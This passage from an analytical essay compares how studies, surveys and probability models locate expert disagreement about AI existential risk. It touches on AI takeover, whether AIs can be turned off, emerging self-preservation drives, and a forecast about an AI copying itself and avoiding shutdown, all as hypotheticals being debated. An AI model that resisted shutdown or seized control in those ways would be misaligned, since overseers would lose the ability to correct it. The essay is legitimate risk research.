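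| Forecast | What will be true | Your own AI assistant will be at least as smart as an AI trying to persuade you (LeCun) |
| Causal | What leads to what | The assistant will stop persuasive attacks as a spam filter stops junk mail (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What something counts as | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) |

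The labels are sometimes inconsistent. PEEL attributes another premise to Yampolskiy, that guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Like the perpetual safety machine, this premise describes one thing as another, but PEEL labels it causal. The inconsistency matters because the study's main results are counts of these labels.

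Yampolskiy never stated the first row's premise about bug-free software. Assuming his argument was coherent, PEEL inferred the premise because the conclusion wouldn't follow without it. PEEL added at least one such premise to the arguments for 76% of the conclusions. Speakers left evaluative premises unstated most often, and PEEL had to infer 42.5% of them.

PEEL compares two speakers by finding claims that can't both be true and sorting these disagreements into roots and derivatives. A derivative disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled the root. Suppose two people disagree about whether safety research will be finished in time because they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. The arrival date is the root. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the roots include how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

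This distinction could help with a problem in Carlsmith's chain, where a single dispute about takeoff speed can look like two disputes about later premises. If both speakers talked about takeoff, PEEL could identify that dispute as the root. But PEEL doesn't measure how far apart two claims are, so it can't show which of several roots explains most of the gap between forecasts of 1% and 20%.

### What the roots are about

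Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and PEEL classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The share was 37% for conclusions about AI's effects on jobs and 26% for those about its effects on human relationships.

The table shows each type's share of the root disagreements. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all premises in the same arguments.

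| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

On existential risk, about two-thirds of the roots are causal claims or forecasts. Speakers cite many facts about the present, but they dispute them only half as often as expected given how many they cite. So if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on what today's systems can do, most of their dispute would probably remain.

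The authors emphasise that values and definitions play a larger part in the debate about relationships. Values and definitions do make up more of the roots in that debate than in the other two. But speakers also mention values more often when they talk about relationships, and the gap between 30% and 26% is well within the study's margin of error.

The large number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pairs all come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues account for this in their margins of error. They don't account for one guest supplying several conclusions, so a few guests who supplied many could have a large influence on the results.

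Some pairs also match interviews recorded years apart, such as those with the chip designer Jim Keller (episode 70) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (episode 475). The most common optimistic argument about the speed of progress, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That was much easier to believe in the podcast's early years than it is now. When PEEL finds a forecast disagreement between an early guest and a recent one, the two might simply have been looking at different evidence.

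### Two analyses of the same podcast

The two versions of the study make it possible to see how much the results depend on the method.

| Existential risk | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 82 | 209 |
| Opposed pairs judged to disagree | 96% | 82% |
| Causal roots | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast roots | 27% | 26% |
| Factual roots | 19% | 19% |
| Definitional roots | 17% | 4% |
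| Evaluative roots | 1% | 11% |

The main finding held up well, with causal claims and forecasts making up 64% of the roots in the first version and 66% in the second. The other results were much less stable. Definitions went from a significant source of disagreement to a minor one, while values went from almost nothing to 11%. In the first version, optimists used proportionally more forecasts than other speakers, and pessimists used proportionally fewer moral premises. In the second, both sides used about the same mix.

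Part of the change comes from the rules. In the first version, PEEL allowed only one root, and a pair could count as disagreeing because its supporting premises conflicted. The second version allows several roots, but counts a pair as disagreeing only if one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. This stricter test probably explains why the share of disagreeing pairs in the jobs debate fell from 93% to 37%.

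The two versions also explained disagreements between individual speakers differently. The December version traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to one root, whether people can control advanced AI at all, which it labelled factual. The September version traced it to forecast and causal roots and described the two as agreeing about the current state of the technology. Neither man had given a new interview for the study. The two versions suggest different kinds of evidence that might bring them together.

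### How reliable the extraction is

In the September version, PEEL's two extracting models found the same conflict about existential risk 74% of the time. They agreed on exactly which premises were involved 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. This is decent agreement for a difficult task, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes. For example, Yudkowsky's views are widely available online, so a model could fill a gap in his argument with something he wrote elsewhere, and a second model might do the same.

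Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments of 30 speakers against summaries of the interviews. Language models had also written the summaries, so the check couldn't catch anything the summaries had left out or distorted.

Errors can enter even earlier, during transcription. For the December version, an AI service transcribed 383 of the episodes, with a reported accuracy of 98%. If that means 98% of words, a 20,000-word interview would contain about 400 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but omitting a "not" can reverse the meaning of a premise.

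Other errors are about tone. The study's catalogue of arguments includes an optimistic one about relationships, which says that social contact is essential for animals but that people who work in AI may be exceptions and so can do well in isolation. The argument comes from one speaker and sounds very much like a joke.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

The comparison between Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who appeared in separate episodes, shows a limit of the five types. One of their disagreements is about whether the argument for AI risk is coherent and testable. PEEL labelled it "missed_compound", which isn't one of the types, and the authors reclassified it by hand as evaluative.

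That category is an odd fit, because a person who rejects an argument as untestable is disagreeing about what counts as a good reason to believe something, not judging whether an outcome is good or bad. The distrust of theoretical arguments that Scott Alexander described is a disagreement of this kind.

The study made a similar choice for Bostrom and the chemist Lee Cronin, who disagree about whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to these risks. It reclassified only 11 of more than 19,000 disagreements about existential risk, so the percentages barely change. But these cases were noticed only because PEEL had produced an invalid label. Any other disputes about standards of evidence that PEEL labelled "causal" or "forecast" would have gone unnoticed. The study could therefore underestimate how often people disagree about standards of evidence. Adding a sixth type would be an easy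 way to check.

### What each side has in common

PEEL also combines the arguments on each side into a catalogue. On whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control, the optimists' 29 arguments fall into 12 groups, and the pessimists' 35 fall into eight. In the largest pessimistic group, 12 speakers argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. The largest optimistic group has only five speakers, who argue that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so an AI that people designed wouldn't have it.

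Half of the 12 optimistic groups contain a single argument from one speaker. This makes sense if catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, because an optimist has to doubt only one of them. It also means that refuting the most popular optimistic argument would not change most optimists' minds.

The catalogue is useful as a list, but nobody holds all the views on one side of it. Some optimists think people will always be able to switch AI off. Others think a superintelligence would lose interest in us and leave us alone, which is reassuring mainly if we expect to lose control of it. A policymaker who read the optimistic column as one position would find it full of contradictions, because it combines the views of different people.

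### Would the speakers agree?

The people whose arguments were mapped by PEEL and AMTAIR were not consulted. Koçak and colleagues present this as an advantage, since PEEL can compare people who have never met and would never agree to take part in a study. They also acknowledge that they analyse what people said, which may not be why they believe it, and that a real conversation might resolve some of the disagreements and create others. Two readers other than Carlsmith checked AMTAIR's extraction of his argument.

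Inferred premises are the most likely to be wrong. Suppose a guest argues that AI won't threaten us because it has no urge to dominate. The missing premise could be that nothing without such an urge can be dangerous, which is easy to refute because viruses are dangerous and have no urges. It could also be that the urge to dominate is the main danger, which is much more plausible. If PEEL adds the first premise, it will find a disagreement with Yudkowsky over something the guest never believed.

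A guest's silence about a claim is also easy to misread. In one of the study's examples, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, describes measured reductions in loneliness among users. The authors write that the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest these results, only whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as real. But PEEL compares separate interviews, so a guest who doesn't contest a result may accept it or may never have been asked about it.

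Researchers could test how well language models extract networks by removing the numbers from a review of Carlsmith's report, having a model build a network from the remaining text, and comparing the network's probabilities with the reviewer's. The reviewer could then correct the diagram. Soares would be a particularly good reviewer to ask, since even Carlsmith's carefully written premises didn't fit his thinking. New reviews would be better than the existing ones, which current models may have seen in training.

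## Do surveys and expert discussions find the same points of disagreement?

PEEL compared podcast guests who were interviewed separately, so they could not respond to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 22 participants could. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 working out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists.

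The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast among worried participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap isn't an estimate of how far experts in general disagree.

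Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

### What events before 2030 could settle

The participants also forecast how events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

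The answer to a question can determine whether disagreement grows or shrinks. Riley, a worried participant at 30%, would move up to 35% after a yes and down to 24% after a no. Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, would move up to only 1.3% after a yes and stay at 1.1% after a no. A yes would therefore widen the gap between them from 28.9 percentage points to 33.7, while a no would narrow it to 22.8.

The 5% figure measures how much people would learn from a near-term event, not how much of the gap a node accounts for. Two people's disagreement might be almost entirely about what a superintelligence would want, and nothing that happens before one exists would test that directly.

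A diagram could misplace the disagreement about economic growth. The worried participants' median chance of world growth above 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. A growth node would therefore look like an obvious source of the dispute. But both groups were also split over what such growth would mean for risk. Ten participants thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four saw no connection. Some argued that it would show people could control powerful AI. Even if these participants agreed on the growth forecast, they would still disagree about what it meant.

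### Later, or less deadly

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| Some severe outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
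| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The severe outcomes are extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up.)

The first row is close to MTAIR's definition of HLMI, and a node for HLMI arriving by 2100 would show almost no disagreement. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next: the sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption, while the worried participants thought human-level AI would speed up AI research. MTAIR's takeoff module covers much of this disagreement.

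The gap between the groups narrows mostly because the list of outcomes is widened, though Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that the groups nearly agree over a thousand years. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's median probability is about 170 times the sceptics'. Including the other severe outcomes by 2100 reduces the ratio to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3.

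The project also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A world where AI had permanently taken power from billions of living people wouldn't count, although it probably would under Carlsmith's premises. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it might be misleading.

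Most of the participants' written arguments fell into four areas, and the diagrams have at least a rough place for each.

| Area of disagreement | Nearest nodes |
|---|---|
| Whether AI will become capable enough in time | Carlsmith's timelines; MTAIR's arrival and takeoff modules |
| How common goals that lead an AI to kill everyone are | Carlsmith's alignment difficulty; P4 and P5 in the fault tree |
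| Whether killing everyone will remain very hard | Pilditch's nodes for power and susceptibility |
| Whether society will respond adequately | Carlsmith's high-impact failures and disempowerment |

This is decent support for the diagrams, since the participants weren't filling one in. The last area also fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, where disempowerment accounted for the largest share of the gap. The second area matches the diagrams less closely. Several sceptics argued, like Goertzel, that an AI with alien goals might be indifferent to people, and neither Carlsmith's premises nor the fault tree has a separate node for that step.

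The four areas came from reading the arguments, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap each one explains. The critical essay *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* calls the project the best of its kind but objects that its cruxes can't be used to update a model of the world. A diagram at least shows which other beliefs should change when one belief changes.

### Tools and agents

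*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used a survey instead. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on objections that came up in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The averages for six of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
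|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

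Field found two clusters of beliefs. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that AI would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off, and that others overstated the risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Safety researchers and academics differed more, on average, over whether people could turn a bad AI off (1.64 points) than over whether AIs would be mere tools (0.52) or whether drives for self-preservation would emerge (0.36). This suggests that "Agentive AGI?", which Cottier and Shah called a strong crux, is not where the two groups disagree most, even though the result above looks like strong support for it. Carlsmith's reviewers similarly disagreed little about the incentives premise and much more about disempowerment.

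That comparison probably includes only seven safety researchers, since every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The answers about timelines and existing methods are probably also out of date.

Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or better. People who knew it less well were more likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

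The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Reading a short passage about AI risk during the survey barely changed anyone's answers, and the sceptics in the eight-week project learned the arguments thoroughly without changing their minds.

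The survey also shows why asking experts whether a risk deserves concern is a poor substitute for asking how likely it is. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They can consistently hold both views, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still be worth worrying about.

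### Can a general outlook be a node?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the dispute wasn't about AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began with the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

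Both sides doubted outcomes that depend on a long chain of events. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in the same way.

An outlook can also include expectations about unforeseen outcomes, as a conversation between two participants suggests. Blake, a sceptic, agreed that current safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why humans would be fine in nearly all of them.

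A modeller could represent this part of Blake's outlook in a Bayesian network as a node for whether the future will follow any path that people have already described. Blake and Wesley might both say that it probably won't, but they would disagree about the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The network would make their dispute clearer than the conversation did.

Distrust of theoretical arguments is harder to include in a model, but a claim such as "arguments with this many untested steps usually fail" can also have a probability. The outside-view inputs of the 2023 model allow for something like it. Suppose a sceptic accepts that the worried group's argument implies a 20% risk if it is sound, and thinks there is no risk otherwise. If they give the argument a 10% chance of being sound, they should estimate the risk at 2%. To reach 0.12%, they would have to give it a 0.6% chance. That is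 much more doubt than a general suspicion of long arguments, so the sceptics must also have had specific reasons to think AI wouldn't kill everyone, and those belong in ordinary nodes.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* doubted that trust in theory was a general outlook. One pointed out that the worried group might trust long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the trust might result from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a bad guide. If so, an arrow from "trusts theory" to "expects catastrophe" would point the wrong way. Asking the same people about unrelated forecasts would help to show whether their trust in theory is general.

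Trust in particular people may be a bigger obstacle. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't have changed at all. The participants were probably treating a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, but each group gave weight mainly to changes of mind on its own side. A node for "these researchers reason well" would record this difference in trust without giving the two groups any evidence they both accept.

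### Are the numbers good enough to compute with?

A more basic objection to every diagram with numbers is that people know too little about these questions for their probabilities to mean much. The eight-week project provides some evidence for this. One question was whether AIs would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, a yes was one of their strongest reasons to become more worried, but when they spent about an hour, the median participant said a yes would lower their forecast of existential catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%. Individual forecasts given a yes ranged from 6% to 90%.

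Most of the numbers in a Bayesian network are conditional probabilities like these. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction of an effect, it can also change which node seems to explain a disagreement. Large differences in answers to simple questions are therefore more reliable than precise estimates of how much of the disagreement a node explains.

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides too much. His example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so your *Belief* in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility*, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. If you estimate from only the three sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

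To record an expert's view, he suggests the three numbers of Dempster–Shafer theory, which the MTAIR team had also considered: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. He then shows how two people with the project's starting medians could have the same Belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
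| Worried participant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These two would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it, which comparing 0.1% with 25% can't show. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and based on their arguments, he expects that their Beliefs did differ. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

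Those are good questions, but the size of the disagreement depends heavily on how the arithmetic treats ignorance. Lohn calculates the last column by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, leaving out the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 25% for the sceptic and 50% for the worried participant, reducing their disagreement from 250-fold to twofold.

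Combining experts' judgments causes similar trouble. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a Belief of 4.2%, while another, Yager's rule, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these varied outcomes an important shortcoming and accepts that Belief is as hard to elicit accurately as probability.

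Lohn also contributed to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It is mostly about misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but many of the problems it covers also apply to the diagrams here.

The workshop found that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against, and that few people understand both AI and the field where it might do harm. Language models could give estimates instead, but people would then be relying on AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems.

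There is no agreement about which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Checking this assumption quickly gets harder as inputs are added, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The report recommends using several models with different assumptions, since differences between their results show which assumptions matter most.

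Validating these models is the hardest problem, because nobody can check them against catastrophes that haven't happened. One substitute is to test whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. In a model of disagreement, though, a change in that order might reflect a real difference between the experts rather than a flaw in the model. Kokotajlo, for example, disagrees with Garfinkel on different points than he does with Aschenbrenner.

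### Decisions imply probabilities

Modellers can reply that people have to act anyway, and that their actions imply probabilities whether or not they state them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a milder version of this point, that a risk model should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty and doesn't need to predict the future perfectly.

In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe was above 10%. Someone who agrees with the costs assumed there, refuses to give a probability and opposes the delay is acting as if the risk is below 10%. Lohn's three numbers don't avoid this problem, because a policymaker given a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Acting on Plausibility alone would mean treating almost any poorly understood danger as nearly certain.

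The reply is right, but it doesn't justify a full Bayesian network. Opposing the delay implies a belief that the risk is below 10%, but not a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, let alone the 30 probabilities that Pilditch had to estimate.

A decision also depends on what people value. One sceptic in the eight-week project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. In the delay example, that would make sense for someone who put the loss from a year's delay at less than 0.5 units instead of 5. Delay would then be worthwhile at either probability, so the difference between 1% and 25% would not be a crux for that person.
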